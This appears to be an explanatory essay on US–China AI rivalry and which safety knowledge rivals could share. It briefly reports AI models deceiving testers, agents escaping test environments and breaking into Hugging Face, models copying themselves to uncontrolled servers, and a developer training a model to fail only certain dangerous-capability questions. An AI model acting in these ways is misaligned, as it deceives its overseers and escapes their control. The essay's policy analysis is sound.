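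A country that shares safety knowledge also has trouble knowing whether its rival has reciprocated. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors checking an arms control agreement would have to look deep into each country's military and commercial secrets. Incident reports would be similarly hard to verify. If the United States described five near-failures and China described two, nobody in Washington could tell whether China had experienced only two, and the Chinese government might not know either. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents.

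The reciprocity argument is strong for knowledge that improves capability, since a company that shares it and gets nothing in return shortens its own lead. The argument is weaker for knowledge that also protects the giver. Suppose an American company finds that a common training method teaches models to deceive their testers. If it warns Chinese companies and gets nothing in return, it gives up a small advantage but makes a Chinese model less likely to escape control and reach American networks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a firm supporter of chip controls, has predicted that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend.) If he is right, Americans have a selfish reason to tell those projects how to avoid the risks.

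The security side can answer that Chinese companies would then get their safety research free and spend the savings on capability. Giving knowledge away also leaves less to bargain with. Both points are fair but hard to measure, and the second matters only if Beijing would give something in return for the knowledge. IFP recommends both protecting American leadership in AI and using the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification methods. These talks would let the two governments find out whether reciprocity is possible before either had given up much. China already contributes something, because foreign safety researchers can study its companies' open-weight models.

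### Whether a lead buys caution

As in the race model, a country far enough ahead can stop to test its models without being overtaken. In January 2025, Amodei wrote that export controls are meant to keep democracies at the forefront of AI. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed slowing the growth of capability so that safety work could keep up. His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on limits, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed holding safety talks with China while keeping chip controls in place.

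Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the American lead is only seven to nine months. If Chinese companies carried on at their present pace, taking an extra year would leave American companies three to five months behind. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, roughly the time Amodei wants, by acting against distillation and evasion of export controls. Those measures would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has an interest in promoting them.

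Chinese companies might slow down too, however, because they learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also expects slower American progress to slow China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both countries, calls the belief that China would press on and win "complete BS". But nobody has tried such a slowdown, and even a 14-month lead would cover a delay of one year but not two.

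Many safety precautions require only a very small lead over rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and that the safety rules legislators were then discussing would reduce that lead by perhaps 1 or 2%, or about two weeks at most. These rules include California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large companies to disclose information such as what they forbid their models to do. The argument for keeping a margin over rivals matters much more for a deliberate slowdown than for testing and disclosure.

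It also isn't clear which company would use the lead to slow down. American companies as a group are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but they are much closer to each other, so a company that slows down alone will probably fall behind another American company long before a Chinese one. Amodei's second step is meant to deal with this, but he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. President Trump dismissed calls for the government to step in, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", and The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In July 2026, American companies were months ahead, but the lead hadn't made them cautious enough to prevent nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

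Supporters of the margin argument can say that seven months is too short for anyone to relax and that the answer is a longer lead, but leads are hard to lengthen. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that one company in China could make near-frontier models, and that whether it kept up would depend on its access to chips. By 2026 Moonshot and Zhipu also had models near the frontier. Huey-Meei Chang, a specialist on Chinese science policy, told the Senate that Americans lack the means to find out how long their lead will last.

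A very long lead could also provoke an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a country that fears an AI-enabled first strike might attack before its rival is ready, even if such a strike is technically impossible. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that AI won't let any country safely disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, which makes a lead less frightening but also less valuable. Mueller's ways to prevent an attack include hardening AI facilities and threatening retaliation, but also reassuring the rival through openness or shared technology. A government that wants a long lead may therefore need to share some information or technology to keep that lead safely.

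### The case as Beijing makes it

Chinese officials know that Washington wants to keep China behind, because in 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April 2026 that export controls and a shortage of capital limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would supply 4% as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. American officials say their main concern is military use, and that may be true, but the controls also hold back a Chinese company that can't buy chips for a translation service.

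Many in China saw the September 2026 calls to slow down as a continuation of this policy. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty: if the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

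Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, read Guo's reply more narrowly, telling The Indian Express that the ministry had rejected the framing without taking a position on any particular way to slow AI development. Amodei had paired slower development with a ban on chip sales and measures against distillation and theft of model weights. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a package along with its safety benefits.

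Whether a slowdown would freeze the American lead depends on who slows. ChinaTalk estimates that the lead would shrink or stay about the same if only American companies did. But if China slowed too and the chip controls stayed, both countries would keep their present positions, and the United States would still be restricting China. The Chinese objection is sound in that case, and Amodei is fairly open about this, since he presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. The security side in Washington replies that the United States needn't give up an advantage over a state it distrusts to make an agreement look fair, and that China would also be safer if models stayed under control. That may be true, but it gives Beijing little reason to accept second place as a condition of an agreement.

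Self-reliance is prudent for a country whose suppliers may stop selling to it. China also has evidence of American spying. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers, as The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported in 2014. But if the American agencies are right about distillation, Chinese companies depend on American models far more than talk of self-reliance suggests. And a country can make its own chips without keeping quiet about safety. Zhao notes that a Chinese standards committee has published a safety framework that warns of models deceiving their evaluators and breaking out of test environments, dangers that also worry American companies.

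The Chinese government guards its AI researchers as well as its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal what they knew. The authorities also feared that the Americans might detain them, as Canada had detained Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. The fear has some basis, but researchers who stay at home lose the personal contact that teaches them what papers leave out. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the two countries could still share good practice in managing AI's effects on society. In TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he suggests discussing chip exports at separate meetings, which would let both governments keep guarding their capabilities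 while they talk.

### Distrust of a state and distrust of people

Some people in the United States distrust researchers of Chinese origin because they distrust the Chinese government. The best argument for this is that the Chinese government can put pressure on these researchers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can threaten relatives who still live in China. Ding, the engineer convicted of spying on Google, was a Chinese citizen.

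The law doesn't bind an American citizen with a Chinese surname, and even among Chinese citizens suspicion would mostly fall on the wrong people. If ten out of 10,000 researchers of Chinese origin were passing on secrets, to take a hypothetical figure, an employer who suspected all of them would be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Most Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions stay, so the employer would also be alienating people it will probably keep working with. The largest accusations of 2026 don't support suspicion by origin either, because the alleged copying relied on false accounts and resellers and didn't require anyone inside an American laboratory.

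A single person with access to a frontier model's weights could do enormous damage, so even a small chance of betrayal justifies limiting who can reach the weights and recording what they do there. Those rules work best when they apply to everyone, since a foreign intelligence service can pay or blackmail an employee born anywhere. Rules about institutions can also avoid judging individuals by birth. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who leads national security policy at Anthropic, described to the Senate how the company bars customers based on who owns them rather than where a person comes from. In Ding's case, the warning sign was his undisclosed work with two Chinese companies, and an employer can ask about such work without asking about anyone's ancestry.

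## The case for sharing safety knowledge while guarding capability

People who favour partial sharing want governments and companies to decide case by case what knowledge to share. They might give a rival a form for reporting AI accidents but keep back the questions that test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed guide to such decisions. Its 22 authors all work at institutions in Europe or North America, so it probably reflects Western worries about cooperation better than Chinese ones.

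### What cooperation between rivals involves

The paper defines coordination as acknowledging shared views or pursuing the same goals separately, and collaboration as pursuing a goal together. Cooperation covers both. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union coordinated in Seoul in 2024 when they signed a statement about the kind of AI they wanted, which involved no joint work. The American and British institutes collaborated when they tested OpenAI's model o1 together before its release. Coordination is easier between rivals because neither has to give the other's engineers access to its systems.

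States have reasons to cooperate with a rival even on technology that affects their power. Some dangers cross borders and no state can manage them alone, which is why the United States and China agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Other dangers shrink only if both sides hold back, as when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leading country may also share a protective technology with a rival because an accident on the other side would hurt it too, as the United States did with locking devices for nuclear weapons.

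Rivals also cooperate to reduce uncertainty. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly unarmed planes over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Finally, rivals may pool money and expertise, as they did for the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project. This reason is weaker for AI, where single companies already pay for the largest projects. The other reasons apply fairly directly, since a badly controlled model can do damage abroad and each government would like to know what the other is building.

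Universities and companies already screen foreign partners. An academic may have to check a colleague's institution against sanctions lists, look for military links and consult the US list of export-controlled items. Bucknall and colleagues think few of these checks address the specifics of a given technology, and they propose four questions for AI safety research.

### Four risks and four research areas

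Cooperation can advance everyone's capabilities, because a safety discovery may also make models stronger. A country that wants the benefit for itself then has a reason to work alone, and a country that fears the capability may not want the research done at all. Cooperation can also help a rival catch up, if the rival learns more from the joint work or from the access that comes with it.

Sharing safety knowledge can expose sensitive information about things other than AI. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers need to know where that infrastructure is weak, and few governments would tell a rival that. Sharing can also give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software both sides use.

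The paper rates four areas of research against these risks:

| Research area | Advances everyone's capabilities | Advances the rival's | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
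| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification mechanisms are well suited to international cooperation because they check a claim that someone has already made, whereas an evaluation looks for something unknown. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, the verifier only has to confirm or refute that. The two sides can agree beforehand which claims to check, much as the Open Skies countries agreed on sensors. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a partner who helped write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues would reduce the risk of hidden flaws by developing the software in public and paying people who find them. They also think joint work is particularly useful here because countries are more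 likely to trust a method they helped build.

Shared protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer must do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They score lowest on every risk because they mostly codify what all the parties already know, and nobody needs access to anyone else's systems. Politics can still influence standards, however. Chinese companies and officials have promoted standards that suit them at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. World trade rules then help them justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. The paper treats such abuse as the exception.

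Infrastructure is less suitable for cooperation because it has so many uses, and a computing cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train a weapon. Evaluations are less suitable because testers need to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so are useful to any developer. Asking a model to "think step by step", for example, greatly improved results on many tasks. The paper doesn't advise against cooperation in these areas, but suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces biased or false content.

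No rating goes above moderate, which seems to favour cooperation, but the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only the risks. The paper leaves the benefits of each area to later work. This matters most for protocols, because if a protocol is safe to share because everyone already knows what is in it, a rival learns little from it. A common definition of an incident would help Chinese and American engineers compare their failures, but it wouldn't teach them how to prevent them.

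### Safety work that also improves the product

The paper's example of safety research that also improves capability is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that the second gives its answers higher scores. If people prefer refusals to instructions for making a bomb, the model learns to refuse such requests. People also prefer clear, relevant answers, so the same training makes the model more useful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

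A company that taught a rival to use RLHF for safety would also improve the rival's products. The method works regardless of what its human raters prefer. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that RLHF can train a model to support freedom and equality or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

None of the four areas in the table includes methods like RLHF that make the model itself safer. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier paper on unofficial dialogues, covers such methods in more detail and lists three kinds of technical work that should add little to capability. The first tries to keep AI systems safe when they interact, since even simple trading programs contributed to the 2010 "flash crash" in American financial markets. The second aims to stop systems from seeking money or influence that their task doesn't require,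 which may make them less capable. The third detects when a system is behaving strangely. Guest and Williams still expect many technical safety insights to help capability at least somewhat, and they don't say how much help would be too much.

### Three items, three decisions

An incident-report format is a blank form with fields for what happened, how serious it was, how people noticed and what they changed afterwards. Governments could publish it for every developer in the world to use without advancing anyone's capabilities or giving a rival access to a system. The main danger is that one country might push for a definition of "incident" that leaves out its own failures.

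Completed reports need more care. A report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face could show a Chinese developer how they escaped their test environment and which warning signs people missed. But it could also reveal how capable the agents were, or expose an unpatched security hole. A sensible compromise would be to publish a summary, without working attack code, once the hole was patched. If the failure was still spreading, the two governments could use their new line of communication for AI incidents to exchange only what was needed to stop it.

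A method for verifying an agreement can be quite simple. Suppose two governments agree that developers must report any training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and an inspector counts 10,000 chips in a data centre, each capable of at most 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Together the chips can do at most 10¹⁹ a second, so a run would take at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit. The inspector can therefore tell that a 60-day run on these chips stayed below the limit without learning anything about the model's design or training data. Checking that the developer didn't also use chips elsewhere is harder, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks of chip shipments as a backup.

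Counting chips doesn't make a model more capable, so the remaining risks are exposed security arrangements and faked compliance. The governments could publish the method and any software so outsiders can try to break them. They would tell only each other which sites inspectors visited and whether each run stayed within the limit. Each government would keep its chip designs and security plans to itself.

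A test set for biological-weapons knowledge consists of questions and answers that experts wrote to check whether a model could help someone make or spread a pathogen. Asking the questions doesn't improve models in general, but a state that wanted such a weapon could use the scores to see whether its own model was becoming more helpful. The answers contain specialist knowledge, and even the choice of questions might show which steps experts consider difficult. A dishonest developer who had the questions could also train a model to fail only those questions and keep the rest of its knowledge.

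The questions and answers should therefore stay with a few vetted institutes, possibly in allied countries. Governments could still share the method with a rival, including how to compare people who use the model with people who only search the web, and what result should trigger stronger safeguards. As with other test results, they could report only that a model had crossed the threshold. More ambitiously, one country could run its test on the other's model in a sealed computing environment that hid the questions from one side and the weights from the other. Bucknall and colleagues mention early trials suggesting that such an environment can keep test data private.

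Some dangerous-capability tests need less secrecy than this. Guest and Williams distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowing how to build a bioweapon, from evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server its developer doesn't control. They would share technical details only about testing evasive capabilities, because it is hard to see how a rival would weaponize a model that escapes all human control. They concede that the same methods may help people build AI agents that work better on their own.

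### What later proposals would share

Researchers from several countries have since adopted the item-by-item approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference that April, described "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would themselves benefit from sharing widely. It compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison fits incident reports better than training methods, because an explanation of why one company's rudder failed doesn't increase the range of another company's plane.

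The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Its first example of a mutual interest is thresholds for unacceptable risk. It also calls for shared reporting of serious incidents and for hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing proprietary information. It counts some risk evaluations as a mutual interest too, with an exception for sensitive intellectual property. The document cites Bucknall and colleagues for the idea, and Bucknall, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both, so it isn't independent support. But it does show that people at rival companies in both countries were willing to put their names to a list of shared priorities.

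Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for topics that suit talks between governments. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, they compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents and found that both countries were concerned about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems.

For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six participants in unofficial AI dialogues to rate twelve topics for talks by how feasible progress was and how much it would matter. AI-enabled biological, chemical and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, misuse by non-state actors, and nuclear risk rated highest overall. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source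 software. The poll covered only 13 people, all from Kimmel's contacts and their referrals, so it is at most a rough indication of informed opinion.

Some Chinese experts recommend a similarly narrow approach. A commentary from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, ahead of malfunctioning AI and broader effects on society. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China, another expert calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on evaluation, shared terminology and communication about incidents.

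Biology is therefore both a popular subject for talks and one of the riskiest on which to share tests. The two governments could discuss it without exchanging test questions about pathogens. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* also recommends screening commercial orders for synthetic DNA. Requiring suppliers to check their customers reveals very little about how to make a weapon.

Governments can agree on a topic without agreeing on what its terms mean. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to support the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage, but neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon failed. A shared vocabulary and limits on countable things, such as chips, would at least make it easier to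 tell when either side had broken a promise.

### Whether the line between safety and capability holds

Security officials can object that the line between safety and capability knowledge is too blurred to guide decisions. RAND gives three examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) directly serves both safety and capability. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can be used to train it to do so. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs. Those designs are no safer, but they especially help developers with few chips, including Chinese companies under export controls.

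RAND's commentary also argues that giving China "seatbelts and brakes" could help it drive faster and more dangerously. If Chinese organisations trusted an AI system more, they might use it in weapons or power grids, where a remaining fault could do more damage. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* unintentionally supports part of this argument by saying that doubts about safety are holding back AI adoption. If so, safety knowledge has economic and perhaps military value even when it doesn't change a model's test scores.

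These points are a strong argument against sharing training methods, but a weaker one against all sharing. The seatbelt argument assumes that China would otherwise wait to use AI. If its army or companies will use AI anyway, better safeguards may prevent more accidents than they encourage. The risk of sharing also depends on what a rival already knows. Researchers published the main ideas behind RLHF in 2017, so discussing them with Chinese engineers now would give away almost nothing. Sharing a new method would give away more, and RAND thinks even a lead of months could be important if AI progress speeds up.

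RAND recommends avoiding technical cooperation but discussing risk-management rules, danger thresholds and incident reporting, which are close to the protocols that Bucknall and colleagues rate safest. It adds that Americans could learn from China, because all three of China's existing regulations on AI systems require some form of incident reporting. The main disagreement is over sharing technical methods. Sharing some of these is easier to defend than sharing RLHF. Examples include ways to permanently remove dangerous knowledge from a model, which the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* calls for in open-weight models. The best-known open-weight models are Chinese, so Americans would also benefit if China had these methods.

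### When caution becomes refusal

People who blame hostile framing have the opposite worry. An official who approves an exchange that later helps a rival may lose his job, but nobody will blame him for an accident that an exchange might have prevented. He is more likely to refuse if the review lists four risks and no benefits. Reviews also multiply, and a method might need approval from five offices, such as the company's lawyers, a university, a funding agency and a ministry in each country. If each office approves four out of five requests, only about one method in three gets through. A six-month review would also use up most of the seven months by which Chinese models trail American ones.

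People can avoid some export restrictions by publishing, since American export rules generally don't apply to published research. But confidential incident reports can't be published, and publishing doesn't help a researcher who fears that any contact with China will look bad. Governments could list in advance the items that need no permission, such as report forms and definitions, and set a deadline for decisions on the rest. They could also require reviewers to write down what might happen if the rival country didn't learn of a danger.

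Chinese critics doubt that Americans themselves separate safety from capability. A commentary on the website China-US Focus says that American efforts to suppress Chinese technology have greatly reduced China's willingness to cooperate on AI. Critics can point to Chris McGuire, the former American official. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes him as wanting safety agreements that would probably "place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest limits on American capabilities. Such limits might be justified on safety grounds, but Beijing would have reason to treat them as a bargain over capability. Talks about a reporting form are easier to keep separate from that dispute, though Kimmel recalls that China suspended even climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

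### What would show whether the line holds

Neither Bucknall and colleagues nor RAND measured how much capability spreads along with safety knowledge, but researchers could do so by training two copies of a model, one with a safety method and one without, and comparing them on safety tests and on ordinary tests of science and programming. If only the safety scores rose, that would be good evidence that people can share the method without making models more capable. RLHF would probably fail this trial, while a method that removes dangerous biological knowledge should pass.

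Researchers could also check RAND's claim about tests by training a model on half of a test set, starting with a harmless subject, and measuring how much it improved on the other half. A large improvement would mean that the questions teach a skill and need protection. If the model had only memorised answers, the main reason for secrecy would be to keep the test valid.

Spillovers from basic research take longer to appear. Researchers could follow a random sample of safety papers for several years and count how many led to more capable models, and how soon. RAND's few cases from interpretability prove that spillover happens, but estimating how common it is would also require counting the papers that led to nothing similar. Researchers could also study the use of Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, two sets of evaluation software that anyone can use. If shared infrastructure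 helps rivals much, rival developers should have adopted these tools for capability work and gained from them.

Testing the seatbelt argument requires evidence about what people do with safer systems. If Chinese hospitals or power companies began using AI in riskier jobs soon after adopting a foreign safeguard, and accidents rose, RAND's worry would be justified. To test the worry about refusal, governments and universities could publish how many proposed exchanges they received, how many they approved and how long each decision took. If reviewers rejected blank incident forms as often as biological test sets, they would not be judging item by item.

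## Does hostility alone reduce scientific exchange?

Hostile attitudes are a separate barrier only if they reduce scientific exchange beyond what laws and investigations prevent. Nobody has measured this for AI safety, so the best evidence comes from science as a whole, mostly from the United States and China since 2016, when their relations began to worsen quickly.

### The China Initiative and the NIH investigations

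Attorney General Jeff Sessions launched the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against Chinese economic espionage, on 1 November 2018. According to Lewis, in *Criminalizing China*, the FBI director counted more than 2,000 active investigations linked to the Chinese government by June 2020. The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, so it had a reason to concentrate on China. But it also looked for espionage in universities, where most research is meant to be published.

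Few of the investigations reached court. Reporters at MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021. Courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants by then, though many of the others were still awaiting trial or lived in China, beyond the courts' reach. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Mazzocco and Mei (2022) note in *How U.S.-China Tensions Have Hurt American Science* that many cases concerned lesser offences, such as wire fraud, tax violations or failure to disclose Chinese funding.

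Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee was the first academic to stand trial under the China Initiative. His trial ended in a mistrial and he was later acquitted, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ's China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. By then his laboratory had closed and his research group had dispersed. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw very little evidence that anyone had passed trade secrets to China. That describes the university cases fairly well but is too sweeping for industry, since a jury had convicted a Chinese intelligence officer in November 2021 of plotting to steal aviation secrets.

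The Justice Department closed the initiative in February 2022, after a review ordered by Matthew Olsen, its head of national security. Olsen concluded that the initiative was "not the right approach", and civil rights groups complained that it had created a climate of fear among Asian Americans, according to the American public radio station WFDD (2022). Olsen still regarded the Chinese government as a serious threat. According to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*, he replaced the initiative with a strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and said that attracting the best researchers from around the world was itself a matter of national security.

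The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ran its own campaign. In August 2018 its director asked universities to look for foreign funding that their scientists had not disclosed. Mazzocco and Mei report that the agency had raised cases against 189 scientists by 2020, and that at least 54 of them lost their jobs. The agency did find omissions and false statements in grant reports. But according to *Pandora's Box*, a column on health research, the NIH's next director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers.

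These two campaigns make it hard to tell whether scientists who avoided China after 2018 did so because they disliked the country or feared what colleagues would think, or because they feared prosecution.

### What changed after 2016

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of hostility in *Building a Wall Around Science*, a working paper revised in May 2025. They dated the deterioration in relations from as early as 2016, when Donald Trump campaigned for president on the claim that China was an enemy, and followed scientists until the end of 2019. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how an affected and an unaffected group changed over time. If the two groups had moved in parallel before 2016, the gap that opened afterward is the estimated effect.

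Flynn and colleagues collected CVs from ORCID, a website where academics list their careers, for 129,223 people who began a doctorate in science, engineering or medicine worldwide between 2008 and 2019. They used software to guess from names which students were ethnically Chinese. After 2016, the chance that an ethnically Chinese student would choose an American university fell by 3.5 percentage points relative to other students. Flynn and colleagues describe this as a 15% fall, because 24% of the sample enrolled in the United States. Among students from the top tenth of universities, the fall was 5.7 points. Many of these students went to other English-speaking countries, and they were no more likely than before to stay in China.

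For research, Flynn and colleagues used Dimensions, a database of about 140 million publications. They chose a different comparison for each outcome:

| Outcome | Comparison | Change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students starting a US doctorate | Other students | 15% less likely |
| Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities taking a first job in the US | Other graduates of US universities | 4% less likely |
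| Share of Chinese teams' references that go to American papers | Share that goes to British papers | Down 6.5% |
| Share of American teams' references that go to Chinese papers | British teams' share | No clear change |
| Papers by researchers in China who relied on American work | Researchers in China who relied on British work | No clear change |
| Papers by ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Similar researchers of other ethnicities in the US | Down 8 to 11% |

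The ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States were also 10% more likely to stop publishing. So the largest losses of output were among people working in the American system, who could still read every paper and visit nearby laboratories. Researchers in China cited less American work, especially the most highly regarded recent work, but published about as much as before. If lack of access had caused the losses, output should have fallen more in China than among these researchers in the United States.

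### Hostility or policy?

Flynn and colleagues conclude that formal policy alone can't explain these changes and that the evidence points to a chilling effect caused by perceived hostility. They give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

One is that the changes started in 2016, whereas the China Initiative, new limits on student visas in sensitive subjects and the trade war all began in 2018. However, the paper's appendix shows that the kind of prosecutions later labelled part of the China Initiative were under way years earlier. *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"*, a study of 187 people charged under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. Chinese scientists could therefore have had good reason to fear the Justice Department before the initiative began.

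The early start also fits poorly with the explanation that Flynn and colleagues prefer. American doctoral programmes usually close applications around December and ask admitted students to decide by mid-April, so most students who began in autumn 2016 had chosen a programme before Trump secured the Republican nomination. If fewer of them came, something other than his campaign probably caused the first part of the decline.

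Visa refusals are easier to dismiss as an explanation, because American consulates' refusal rate for Chinese students didn't jump in 2016 relative to the rate for other foreigners. This rules out the possibility that consulates quietly became stricter with Chinese students, but students may still have stayed away because they expected delays or a refusal later on.

The effects also reached people whom the government had little reason to pursue. Ethnically Chinese students who had never studied in China became 2.3 percentage points less likely to enrol in the United States, compared with 3.9 points for those who had. Among researchers in the United States, those with no Chinese co-authors, grants, addresses or even references published 8 to 9% less, about the same fall as for those with such ties. People with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of them probably born in America,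 published 5 to 6% less. This is good evidence that the harm was linked to ethnicity. Policy may still have contributed, because people who believe that prosecutors choose targets by surname may fear prosecution whatever their own ties. Flynn and colleagues add that professors of Chinese origin often recruit Chinese doctoral students, so they may have published less partly because fewer students came.

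The comparison between American states is more telling, since they all have the same federal visa rules and prosecutors. The chance that an ethnically Chinese student would enrol at a university in a Republican-leaning state fell by 3.5 percentage points. In Democratic-leaning states it rose by half a point, which is within the margin of error, so practically the whole decline took place in Republican-leaning states. Applications from Chinese nationals to one university in a Republican-leaning state also fell by about a third relative to others after 2016, before any admissions committee or consulate could turn them down. There was no such fall at a university in a Democratic-leaning state.

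But only those two universities supplied usable figures, and the analysis of enrolment doesn't account for each American university's prestige. If Chinese applicants had simply become choosier, the states with fewer famous universities would have lost the most. Even so, this comparison separates the effect of attitudes from that of federal law better than the others do.

Citation patterns are another sign of fear. American teams as a whole kept citing Chinese papers, but teams with at least one ethnically Chinese member cut the share of their references that went to Chinese work by 0.65 percentage points relative to similar British teams. The average share was 2.6%, so this was a drop of about a quarter. No law forbids Americans from citing Chinese papers, and omitting a relevant one makes an article slightly worse. A less troubling explanation is that these teams had fewer recent arrivals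 from China who knew the Chinese literature.

### Scientists with Chinese partners

In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) sorted scientists by their collaborators instead of their names. They compared two groups of US-based heads of research in the life sciences: 35,140 who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, the first group published only about 2% fewer papers than expected, but their work drew about 10% fewer citations. Jia and colleagues can't say whether the research got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite it. The pandemic complicates the results for later years, though the fall began in 2019.

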